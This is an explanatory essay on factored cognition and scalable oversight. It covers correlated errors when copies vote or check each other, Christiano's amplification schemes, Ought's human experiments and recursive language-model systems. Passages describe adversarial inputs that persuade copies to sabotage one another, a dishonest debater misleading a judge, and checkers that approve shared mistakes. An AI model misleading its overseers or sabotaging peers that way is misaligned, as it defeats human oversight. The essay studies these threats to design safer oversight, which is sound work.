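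To add blind spots to the model, suppose that half of all mistakes are invisible to every copy of H, and that each reader catches any other mistake with probability 0.1. The average chance of catching a mistake is still 0.05. In the tree, the probability that a mistake gets past the root rises only from 0.81 to 0.83. On the shared page, the probability that it survives 90 readers rises from 0.01 to 0.50, and the expected number who see it rises from 20 to 50. In this example, a correlation of only about 0.05 between any two readers removes most of the page's advantage and makes its disadvantage worse.

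Voting fails for the same reason. If three copies of H are each wrong with probability 0.1, independently, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. If H always gets the same tenth of questions wrong, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many copies vote. If H gives a particular wrong answer in 60% of her attempts at a question, a majority of three copies chooses it about 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large group almost always does.

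Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this with 13 language models and groups of up to 30 samples from the same model. On a set of school mathematics problems, one sample was right 34.3% of the time, while at least one of 30 was right on 54.4% of the problems. Voting achieved almost none of this possible improvement, because the group's answer converged on the model's most common answer. Differences in how hard the questions were for the model were enough to cause this, even without the samples influencing each other.

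They also give a formula for the effective number of independent voters in a group. For N voters with an average correlation of ρ, this number is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, 30 copies are equivalent to 1.9 independent voters, and adding more copies never raises this above two.

When the samples could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by 26.5 percentage points with one peer and 26.6 with 29. This is some evidence against the idea that a shared page becomes more useful with every extra contributor. But the models were fairly small, and most had to answer before giving any reasoning, so much of the gain may have come just from a second chance to work on the problems.

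On questions that ask for a rough number, such as how many piano tuners work in a city, averaging a model's guesses reduced the error here by only about 6%. Errors shared by all samples of the model accounted for about 87% of the squared error, and averaging does not cancel these out.

Using different models as H only partly helps, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Shared errors also make checking less reliable, because a model that judges another model's work will approve a wrong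 answer if it would have given that answer itself.

A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some of the voters gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones may explain part of this. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the votes were far from independent.

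Human workers also make correlated mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. According to Ganssle, who edits a publication for embedded-systems engineers, 27 programmers each wrote a version, and each version went through a million tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Since these programmers were different people, the errors of copies of a single H should be no more independent.

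There are reasons to expect models to catch mistakes less reliably than people do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that do alignment research, suggests that shared weights and training data may make their outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. The paper adds that training against human reviewers leaves behind the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a mistake that remains is less likely to be caught than an average one.

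Voting can still work under some conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps, votes on every step and discards outputs whose form suggests a correlated error. According to Fortuna and Bertalanič, voting can succeed here only if the model's most common answer to each step is the right one. That is plausible for tiny steps with definite answers, but less so for a question about how to divide a difficult problem.

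*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) concludes that systems should examine the reasoning behind answers, not just count the answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute makes a related distinction in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). Asking H the same question repeatedly removes random noise, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking her different questions. For the multiplication, a checker could split 5019 into 5000 and 19 and add the resulting products, 1755000 and 6669, which avoids the product where the mistake happened.

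UK AISI also asks what a system can do when H is known to be wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but not which ones. Its answer uses a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may rewrite H's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. In the ideal version, Alice can win only if her argument holds under any such changes.

It is hard to decide what to count as "the total". H may rarely be wrong on the questions people normally ask, but a trained debater could steer towards an unusual set on which she is often wrong. A question tree can do the same without anyone intending it, since questions such as "What is the remainder of list #1?" are not typical of what H hears elsewhere. A commenter also asked how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that a larger and more expert team could check some answers, but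 that in practice people might have to choose a value based on how much robustness their resources allowed.

### Reducing random failures

Christiano divides the problem of bad behaviour by H into two parts. Reliability amplification means combining copies of H who each fail occasionally into a group that fails less often. Security amplification means making it harder to find an input that causes failure.

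His example of the first is a person who wants to help but has an urge to do harm on one day in a million. The aim is a group that does harm on only one day in a billion. He would have three copies of this person discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each copy fails with probability 1%. The chance that at least two of the three fail is only about 0.03%, but the chance that exactly one fails is 2.9%, so the group's failure rate depends mainly on how it handles a single failure. If the other two can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the bad proposal wins a third of the time and the group still fails about 1% of the time. If they recognise each other's proposals well enough that the bad one wins only a tenth of the time, the failure rate falls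 to about 0.3%.

Ordinary fault-tolerant computing is easier because all working machines produce the same answer. An open question may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, voting never gets the failure rate below 1%.

A series of decisions is harder still, because the copies may have different plans. To multiply 351 by 5019, one copy may want to split up the first number and another the second. If the group takes its first step from one plan, the other copies must be able to continue it, or the group will depend on a single copy from then on. Christiano therefore wants them to agree on a state of mind that any of them could continue from. In a question tree, this would be a written plan, so a form of shared state is part of the remedy for random failures. But the copies must use some of their 15 minutes to negotiate the plan. The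 scheme also assumes that they have similar abilities, since a single bad copy who was much cleverer than the others could mislead them without their noticing.

Dividing up a task raises the chance of failure. If an answer relies on ten copies and each fails 1% of the time, the whole fails almost 10% of the time. Building groups out of groups repeatedly could make failure almost certain, unless voting lowers the failure rate faster than dividing the work raises it. Christiano thought this plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

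Training a model on the results may remove some random failures without any voting. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Richard Möhn repeated the training scheme of Christiano and colleagues on a very small scale, with an overseer who failed at random. He reports that the model became more reliable than the system that supervised it, though he says the experiment yielded few insights. A model can learn a rule from examples even when a few are wrong, if the wrong ones follow no pattern. If H always makes the same mistake in the same situation, the model is more likely to learn the mistake.

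### Text that misleads whoever reads it

Some inputs may make H behave badly every time. Christiano calls such an input an attack and gives the example of an argument clever enough to persuade a copy of H to sabotage the others. Voting among ten copies that have all seen the argument doesn't help, because it persuades all ten.

A misleading text spreads differently from an accidental mistake. A wrong length makes some calculations wrong, but the people who use it are still trying to help. Someone misled by a text may also copy it into her other messages. If every misled reader puts it where two new readers will see it, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 readers. In a plain tree, an answer goes to one parent, so the text spreads to other branches only if a misled ancestor asks further questions. On a shared page, the text reaches anyone who opens the page, with no further questions needed.

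Christiano proposes making attacks harder through meta-execution, in which copies of H work on small pieces of an input behind pointers. His simplest example is an H who fails whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a different copy looks at each word and others see only a description of how the words relate, the system may be able to work out what the sentence means without anyone reading the phrase. An attacker then has to get the system to produce the phrase during its own work. Copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

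How small the pieces must be depends on how many different inputs people can safely allow. Christiano felt fairly comfortable with 10⁸ possible questions and uncomfortable with 10³⁰. William Saunders, who analysed Christiano's approach, translated these figures into phrases of about two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Christiano estimated that one person could produce 200,000 test questions a year, so testing 10⁸ would take 500 person-years. That is a large but possible project, especially since one attempt at writing a question can yield many variants.

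Small views offer much less protection against a persuasive bad argument, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. The system can check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, with the premises and conclusion all behind pointers, and then whether the sequence of steps should be convincing. But an argument might still seem convincing at every level of analysis. Christiano couldn't construct a plausible example, and wasn't sure whether such an argument should be called misleading. Some judgements also rest on intuitions that H can't break down, and an attacker could target those intuitions.

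A group can also go wrong even when every member behaves well. In one of his examples, one copy works out what the user values and another works out which action best serves those values. Both questions look harmless, but if the description of the values is slightly wrong, the second copy's search may find an action the user would hate. Hiding the text wouldn't have helped, because nobody read anything misleading.

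Small views also make H worse at some tasks. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly. H also can't catch ordinary mistakes in an answer if its pointer stays locked. In the tree model, if two of the four ancestors pass an answer on without opening it, only the other two can check it, and the chance that a mistake gets past the root rises from 0.81 to 0.90. A designer who wants to protect H from bad text therefore has to find another way to check the answers H doesn't read.

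Christiano later added that meta-execution clearly couldn't provide security on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

### A manual that every copy follows

If H sees only a limited range of inputs, somebody could decide in advance how she should respond to all of them. Saunders describes two ways to do this. In the first, a team of AI safety researchers writes a lookup table with 100 million possible questions. Each entry gives the subquestions to ask and a small program that combines the answers. In the second, the team writes an overseer's manual on how to divide up questions, and a person studies and applies it. The team needs a person only because the complete table would be too long to write down.

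He contrasts both with the more usual picture, which relies on hiring well-meaning workers and hoping that their good intentions carry over to the whole system. He doubts this is enough for a large system, since people without special preparation might accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. With a manual, the case for safety rests on the team's knowledge and on its experiments with people who follow the instructions.

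The manual never changes while the system runs, so it fits a purely functional tree. Copies of H can't add mistakes to it during a run, but a mistake already in it can mislead every copy at once. Suppose an instruction in the manual is to give the size of sports fields without their surrounding areas. Every copy who handles a football field will leave out the end zones. A parent who checks the answer against the manual will find it correct, and so will the next 90 readers. If the instruction applies to one workspace in ten, 12 of the 121 workspaces are wrong from the start, without any mistake spreading between them.

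This risk is worth accepting. A commenter on Saunders's scenarios worried that small differences in how people understand words would build up as questions passed from one person to the next. Saunders replied that the manual could give definitions and examples. The manual therefore replaces many unrelated misunderstandings with a few shared ones, which are easier to look for because the team can test the text before anyone uses it.

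Another commenter objected that this returns to the old method, in which researchers must foresee every problem, and which Christiano's approach had seemed to avoid. Saunders partly agreed, but thought that a person with a manual would be more robust than a table. That person could notice a typo in a question and answer it anyway. The team could give the table some of the same ability by adding misspelt versions of its questions and extra questions that check whether an answer makes sense.

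### Repairing what depended on the mistake

Once someone has found a mistake, the remaining work is to correct everything that depended on it. The effort this takes varies more between designs than the effort of changing the original answer.

In the plain tree of 121 workspaces, replacing one bottom answer requires five people to act if the system has saved the earlier work. One gives the new answer, and each of the four ancestors takes it into account. If the system saved nothing, someone has to ask the original question again and all 121 workspaces start over. Recomputing only the branch that contains the mistake takes less work, but H has to know which branch that is, and a mistake such as 91.4 may look reasonable in the answer she receives.

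With a cache of H's actions, the system can delete the entry in which H replied 91.4 and run the tree again. It repeats the stored actions until it reaches that workspace, where a person has to answer. If she replies 109.1, her parent's context no longer matches any stored entry, so a person has to act there too. Nobody has to search for the stored actions that depended on the wrong number, because they no longer match, and actions that H took without opening the length remain valid. If the question came up in three branches, as in the earlier example, the repair takes about 11 actions, one for the question and ten for its ancestors. But if the person who answers makes the same mistake and replies 91.4, the rerun will give the same result as before.

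Correcting the number on the shared page takes one edit, but about 19 readers may already have used the old value. If the system recorded who read which version, it can mark those readers' workspaces as stale. It then has to do the same for anyone who used what they wrote. Many readers may have seen 91.4 without needing it, so some of the rechecking will be unnecessary. Without such a record, someone has to search for the consequences, and searching for "91.4" won't find the area or the turf cost calculated from it.

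| Design | How the system repairs the answer | Actions in the example | What the repair can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree with saved work | Replaces the answer and revisits its ancestors | 5 | Another branch that made the same mistake separately |
| Cache, question asked in three branches | Deletes the entry and runs the tree again | About 11 | The same question in different words, with its own wrong entry |
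| Shared page | Corrects the page and revisits those who used it | About 20, plus later dependents | Work by readers who left no record |

### Letting the system inspect its own work

Finding a mistake may require looking at many workspaces together. Full reflection would allow this, since H could ask other copies questions about the entire tree. In one of Ought's examples, the question is whether any part of the tree explicitly searched through more than 10⁶ possibilities, and the answer is that the largest search covered 220. H might not have learned of this search from the answers she received, even if everyone had reported honestly.

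Reflection could help H trace the football mistake by letting her ask which workspaces contain 91.4 and what each passed on. A copy can answer the first question by reading her own workspace and asking other copies to do the same for each subcall, down to the bottom of the tree. This takes roughly as many calls as there are workspaces, but every copy follows the same instructions and nobody has to understand the whole tree.

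Ought was more interested in trees that go wrong even though every step looks sensible, but it had serious doubts about whether reflection would help with them. Copies who inspect a large computation also see only small parts of it. If the system can't solve a hard problem by combining small steps, it may not be able to understand a large computation that way either. Reflection would then require the ability it is supposed to help provide.

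The doubt is weaker for questions that divide naturally into smaller questions of the same kind, such as counting steps, finding a number or listing the workspaces that used an answer. Judging whether someone split up a problem sensibly does not divide this way, because it requires an idea of the alternatives. Reflection can therefore probably help repair known mistakes long before it can be trusted to find unknown ones.

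The inspectors are also copies of H, so they share her blind spots. If a text misled someone in the tree, the inspectors may have to read it to discover what happened, and it could mislead them too. Keeping the text behind pointers reduces this danger, but an inspector who never sees it may be unable to tell why anyone believed it.

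## Ought's experiments with people: question trees in Mosaic and a shared workspace in Relay

In late 2018, Ought tested both kinds of system with people. In Mosaic, participants worked on separate parts of a question tree and saw only what the tree passed to them. In Relay, participants took turns editing one shared document and one shared program.

### Mosaic

Mosaic supports question trees with pointers. Ought first hoped that a human manager could assign work, but found this harder than expected and built an automatic scheduler. The scheduler never gave two people the same workspace at once. It divided people evenly among the top-level questions and sent them to subquestions before the questions that depended on them.

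Each workspace had a time budget, and Ought later added limits on how many characters could go in and out. It also introduced "oracles", users with full background information and unlimited budgets who answered subquestions directly. If the task were a long multiplication, an oracle could do the additions, since people can clearly break an addition into parts. Participants would then have more time for the parts where decomposition might fail.

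Over two months, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. The total was about 50 participant-hours, including some time for feedback and discussions of strategy. All but one session used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants worked under time pressure in every session except the last, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. Most adults take about two minutes to read a 500-word passage, so few participants could have read one in 90 seconds, let alone answered a question about it.

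Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, and participants solved only a few of those they attempted. An hour of work is 40 turns of 90 seconds, while a person working alone would need only as much time as three to seven turns. In the second session, participants had one hour for five questions, so even ten people working without discussion would have had only two person-hours per question.

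Ought concluded that the time limit made people frantic and might have made the problems harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much people read and write, for example to 400 characters (about 70 words) each way. A participant can then think as long as she likes but can't see the whole problem.

The sessions also showed that participants needed norms. For instance, they didn't know whether to use their whole time budget or return the time they couldn't use well. They collected proposed norms in a shared strategy document, but Ought reports that people did not yet follow them consistently.

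Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time, but it doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem. The participants could presumably have answered most SAT questions by themselves, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a tree can solve problems its members can't solve alone.

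### Relay

Ben Goldhaber ran the Relay experiments for Ought, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

The first participant received the problem, a Google document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes she left, and the next participant took over the document and the code. The chain ended when somebody found the right answer, which Project Euler can check automatically. Relay used a shared mutable workspace, but only one person edited it at a time, so it never changed while someone was reading it.

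In total, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours. Participants solved four problems. (A later count by Ought gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours.)

Most of the problems received little work, so four out of 40 is a less poor result than it looks. Each problem received an average of seven attempts, or 70 minutes, and Ought expected a participant working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 problems had at least five attempts, so the other 15 received 40 minutes or less. Participants also varied greatly in skill, and some could not have solved these problems alone however long they had.

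The longest chain had 41 players, whose task was to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program used a row of true/false entries to track which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly set the entry for the first digit to false. The bug was still there when the last player finished. In the earlier model, where each reader has a 5% chance of catching a mistake, one made at the start would survive 40 readers about 13% of the time. Relay players may well have had a less than 5% chance of catching it, because they needed much of their ten minutes to understand the code.

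Another chain made 13 attempts at a problem and got an answer wrong by only 0.00000001. The problem counts as unsolved, although almost all of the work must have been right.

Ought lists three strategies that seemed to help:

- Participants spent part of their turn preparing the next one, by simplifying the notes or restating the problem.
- They wrote tests for parts of the program. A test lets the next person rely on a piece of code without having to read it.
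- They kept a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start and which needed to become more concrete.

Some also used brackets and strikethroughs to mark notes that later players could skip. These habits took time to develop, because participants usually needed several attempts to learn that making as much progress as possible in their own ten minutes could leave the next person worse off.

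One participant later described finding ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes just to read. People made the most progress when the notes contained a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. They could then ignore most of the document and didn't need to understand the full problem. Such a task is very similar to a subcall. Debugging was harder to separate in this way, because finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

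### The comparison that nobody ran

Mosaic used question trees and Relay used a shared workspace, but they also differed in almost every other way, so comparing them isn't a good test of pure trees against shared workspaces.

| | Mosaic | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mostly SAT reading questions | Project Euler problems |
| Participants | 7 to 10 per session, from AI research organisations | 98 sign-ups, with few regular players |
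| Length of a turn | Usually 90 seconds | 10 minutes |
| What a participant could see | One workspace | The problem, all the notes and all the code |
| Total time | About 50 hours, including discussion | About 47 hours |
| Problems solved | A few | 4 of 40 |

A Relay turn was more than six times as long as a typical Mosaic turn, and this difference could easily matter more than the structure of the workspace. Ought called both sets of experiments exploratory, meaning they were intended to improve its methods, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said it had so far run small experiments with people who knew the research background, and he thought larger ones would be necessary over time.

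In July 2018, Ought planned a more controlled test with about five participants to find out how much harder decomposition is when different people handle the pieces in isolation than when one person does the entire breakdown. The seven Mosaic sessions did not include this comparison.

A proper experiment would give the same questions to four groups:

- People who work alone in the ordinary way.
- People who work alone but have to write out the whole question tree.
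- Teams whose members each see one workspace of a tree.
- Teams whose members take turns at a shared document.

Comparing the first two groups would measure the effort of writing everything down. Comparing the second and third would show how much isolation hurts performance, which is what Ought wanted to know, and comparing the third and fourth would show what a shared document adds. Every group would need the same total working time per question, and both kinds of team the same length of turn. The organisers would have to train participants first, assign them to groups at random and never show anyone the same question twice. They could also plant a known mistake in an early piece of work, then count how many later pieces relied on it and how often the team recovered.

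Detecting a difference between the two designs would take far more time than Ought spent. If one design solves 30% of questions and the other solves 60%, each needs about 40 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At two hours of work per question, the two kinds of team alone would take 160 hours, compared with 97 hours for all of Mosaic and Relay. If the rates were 10% and 20%, each design would need about 200 questions.

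### From answering questions to judging answers

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers by decomposition and began asking them to judge answers that experts had written. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had required extremely large trees. Checking a solution is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, there is little reason to reproduce them piece by piece.

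In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between two experts' answers to a question about a music review. Both experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts could not lie about quotations. Each question produced two answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

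These trees also became too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. If every judge asks six questions, a tree with three levels below the first judge requires 259 judgements. Ought therefore let the experts agree to explore a single path, which requires only four judgements, but it had not yet shown that this method worked reliably. Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but concluded that a few people would have to spend concentrated time developing them.

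Ought's next experiment was smaller and easier to measure. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used claims about film reviews, each of which was either very likely true or very likely false. An expert who had read the review supported each claim with quotations or with subclaims that had their own quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if the combined judgements of every step were favourable.

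| What the judges evaluated | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 28 of 51 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 33 of 51 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 34 of 49 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The arguments helped, since rejecting every claim would have been right only about half the time. Adding a level of subclaims made no clear difference, even though some judges in that setup could read more text. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended on how Ought combined their estimates. Ought chose the rules behind this table after seeing the data. Under another rule it tried, accuracy with subclaims was 55% instead of 69%.

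Some mistakes came directly from how little of the text the judges could see. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but this evidence was too spread out to fit into a short quotation. A judge with access to the whole review might have noticed the problem, but not if she had only 90 seconds to read it.

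The experiment also showed how hard it is to keep people isolated. Software can hide a participant's other workspaces, but many participants judged several steps of the same argument, so they might remember things from other steps that they weren't supposed to know. Ought asked them about this and discarded the judgements of those who said it had happened.

### From experiments to research tools

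Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019, although it had planned to try deeper arguments and longer texts. Evans (2020) presented the film-review results on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai commented there that he could find nothing more recent and that these experiments did not seem very conclusive. He asked what had happened and what it implied for this approach to alignment.

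By 2020, Ought had started building Elicit, a tool for people who make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes automated forecasting as a way to test delegating thinking more generally, but at that point users still did most of the work.

By August 2022, Elicit had become an assistant for reviewing research literature. In an online question-and-answer session, the *AMA*, Ought called Elicit's design an implementation of factored cognition, because people supervise the steps of its reasoning and not just the results. A month later, Ought released a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many calls to language models. Ought was therefore still pursuing decomposition, but it had replaced the human participants with models before finding out how well decomposition worked for people.

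### What the experiments say about decomposition

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that Relay had failed just as anyone with experience of real companies should have expected. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and wrote that most people in real bureaucracies are trying to help but still coordinate badly. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people repeated each other's work, and that eventually someone would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one turn.

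This may well be true of some chains, but not of all of them. In one recorded case, players built on each other's work over three attempts and reached the right answer. Relay also wasn't a direct test of HCH, because nobody had to divide the problem into isolated questions. Wentworth describes people who share everything and can't absorb it in time, which is a problem for shared workspaces at least as much as for trees.

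Another researcher replied that he had predicted the difficulty before anyone played. For a problem that might take one person five hours, he had expected a relay to need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. That is over five times as many turns as Relay had across all 40 problems. Yet he was far more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth was, and thought 30-minute turns would have made a relay more promising. If people on both sides expected Relay to go badly, its failure does little to settle their disagreement.

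The more important disagreement was about whether copies of one person would avoid the problems that companies have. Wei Dai pointed out that economic theories usually blame inefficiency in organisations on their members' conflicting interests, which copies would not have. Wentworth answered that even people who share a goal find it hard to work out who should do what and whose contribution helped. He had seen this in start-ups with about 20 people, where hardly anyone was trying to take undue credit.

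A commenter who had worked on engineering teams gave a more specific reason to doubt that work can be split into small, isolated tasks. A problem with a laser is sometimes best solved by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by discovering that the customer needs something different. The members of his ten-person teams had to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge largely overlapped. He thought the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time. A pure tree would have particular trouble with solutions like these, because the copy working on the laser can't suggest a change to the algorithm unless her parent passes it on.

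Ought's chief operating officer, who writes as jungofthewon, thought people could endlessly trade real-world examples for and against factorisation. She was more interested in how researchers could update their views based on results, and suggested borrowing practices such as preregistration, which means stating methods and predictions before seeing the data.

Wentworth did accept one difference between people and models. A company has to teach a way of working to every employee, so the amount of training grows with its size, whereas developers can train a single model in a detailed protocol and use it in every workspace. Most of Relay's participants left before they had learned how to write for the next person. Wentworth thought that if proposals like HCH depend on this advantage of models, testing such protocols on people should be a high priority.

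## Language-model systems with returned answers and with shared memory

Language models can replace H, so researchers can now run question trees far larger than Ought could staff with volunteers. Systems from 2025 and 2026 use returned answers and shared memory, sometimes in the same program.

### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way for a model to answer questions about a text it can't read in full. A model can take in only a limited amount at once (272,000 tokens for GPT-5, where a token is a word or part of one), and its answers often get worse well before it reaches that limit. A recursive language model (RLM) stores the text as a variable in a Python session that stays open for the whole task, and gives the model only the text's length, its beginning and a way to access the rest. The model writes code, the session runs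 it, and the model sees a shortened version of the printed output. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

The variable works much like one of Ought's locked pointers, because the model can cut up the text and pass pieces on without reading them. The code can also make a subcall, which sends a prompt to another model and returns its reply as text.

Suppose the text contains 3,000 questions and the task is to count those that ask about a location. A run might look like this.

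| Turn | What the model's code does | Variables afterwards | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints the first 500 characters | The text | How the entries look |
| 2 | Makes 30 batches, asks a subcall to count the location questions in each, and saves the replies | The text and a list of 30 numbers | The first few numbers |
| 3 | Adds up the list | The text, the list and the total, 412 | The total |

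Each subcall in the second turn receives an instruction and 100 questions, and returns a number. It has no access to the list or the other batches. If it returns 41 instead of 14, the total is 27 too high, but no other subcall uses the wrong number.

The list itself can change, and faulty code in a later turn could overwrite all 30 numbers. An RLM is therefore a hybrid, with mutable variables inside each node and returned answers between nodes. Seen from outside, the variables are like a scratchpad that one copy of H keeps overwriting and nobody else reads, so they don't make the tree impure. (The model may still answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, as human workers do.)

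At recursion depth 1, subcalls are ordinary model calls without variables. At greater depths, a subcall can have its own Python session. The parent passes the child a text and a question, and the child still returns only an answer. The text becomes a variable in the child's session, so the child, too, can handle data it couldn't read in full.

A predecessor, *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), also gives each subtask its own session, but resumes that session with its earlier history if the parent calls the same subtask again. This lets a subtask build on its previous work, but it also means the first call can affect the answer to the second, even if both have the same input. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. The model opens a local context for each subproblem, reads only that context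 while working on the subproblem, and returns only the answer to the parent.

### What the subcalls contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs on tasks that differ in how much of the text the model needs to answer correctly. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a software project. BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from a few documents out of 1,000. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a list to answer a question about the whole list. OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of users whose entries meet certain conditions.

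The table gives scores out of 100 and average costs per task, with GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling subcalls.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | RLM without subcalls | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 (text too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
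| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement comes from keeping the text in a variable, and subcalls add only a few points. OpenCode, a coding agent that had the text in a file, scored 64.0 and 94.0 on them, slightly higher than the depth-1 RLM.

Subcalls matter more when the model has to understand nearly every entry. Without them, the RLM does worse on OOLONG than GPT-5 reading the text directly, because the RLM's code can only search for keywords. On OOLONG-Pairs, greater depth improved the score substantially, and the average cost was lower than without subcalls. But the task has only 20 queries, and costs varied so much between runs that small differences in average cost mean little.

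Greater depth didn't help every model. Increasing the depth from 1 to 3 for Qwen3-Coder, an open model, raised its BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 68.7 but lowered its CodeQA score from 56.0 to 44.0 and its OOLONG score from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines to the model's frequent syntax errors, since a subcall with its own Python session gives it another place to make them.

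Qwen3-Coder also launched thousands of subcalls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. A budget like the one Ought proposed would have prevented this whether or not the model followed the warning. With GPT-5, the median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct call, but the average was higher because a few runs had trouble finding an answer and kept going.

These RLMs were also slow because they made their subcalls one at a time. The design doesn't require this, since no subcall has access to what another is doing. The RLM prompt in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) offers a function that sends a list of prompts at once and returns the replies in the same order.

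A further experiment shows how much the results depend on knowing how to divide the task. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent steps, and in one version of the RLM they gave the root detailed instructions. The root was to have a subcall list the steps and their dependencies. It was then to send out every step whose inputs were ready, check each answer, and store it in a dictionary for later questions. The subcalls never saw the dictionary, and the root copied into each question only the values needed to answer it.

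| Version of GPT-5.2 | All problems | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 36.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 93.0 |
| RLM with instructions | 65.6 | 32.0 | 99.0 |

Without instructions, the RLM did much worse on mathematics than the model alone, although it did far better on chess. The instructions helped the RLM because it could carry out the steps separately. Similar instructions lowered the overall score of GPT-5.2 without an RLM from 38.7 to 28.6. People wrote the instructions, which amount to a short version of Saunders's overseer's manual, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can follow a good procedure for dividing up problems than that it can devise one.

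### Fixed functions instead of free-form code

The root of an RLM can write any code, so nobody knows in advance how many subcalls it will make or whether it will stop. In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) replace this code with a small library of fixed functions. SPLIT divides a text into pieces, MAP applies an operation to each piece, FILTER keeps the pieces that meet a condition, and REDUCE combines the results. A planner arranges these functions, and the language model reads only the pieces that are not split further. Their system, λ-RLM, is named after the lambda calculus, the minimal language that Elkins used to test Affable.

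The planner can calculate the size of the tree before it starts. If it splits a text of n tokens into k equal pieces, and splits each piece the same way until none is longer than τ tokens, the depth is log_k(n/τ), rounded up. For a text of 128,000 tokens, with k = 4 and τ = 8,000, this gives two levels and 16 pieces for the model to read. The process must end because the pieces get smaller at every level.

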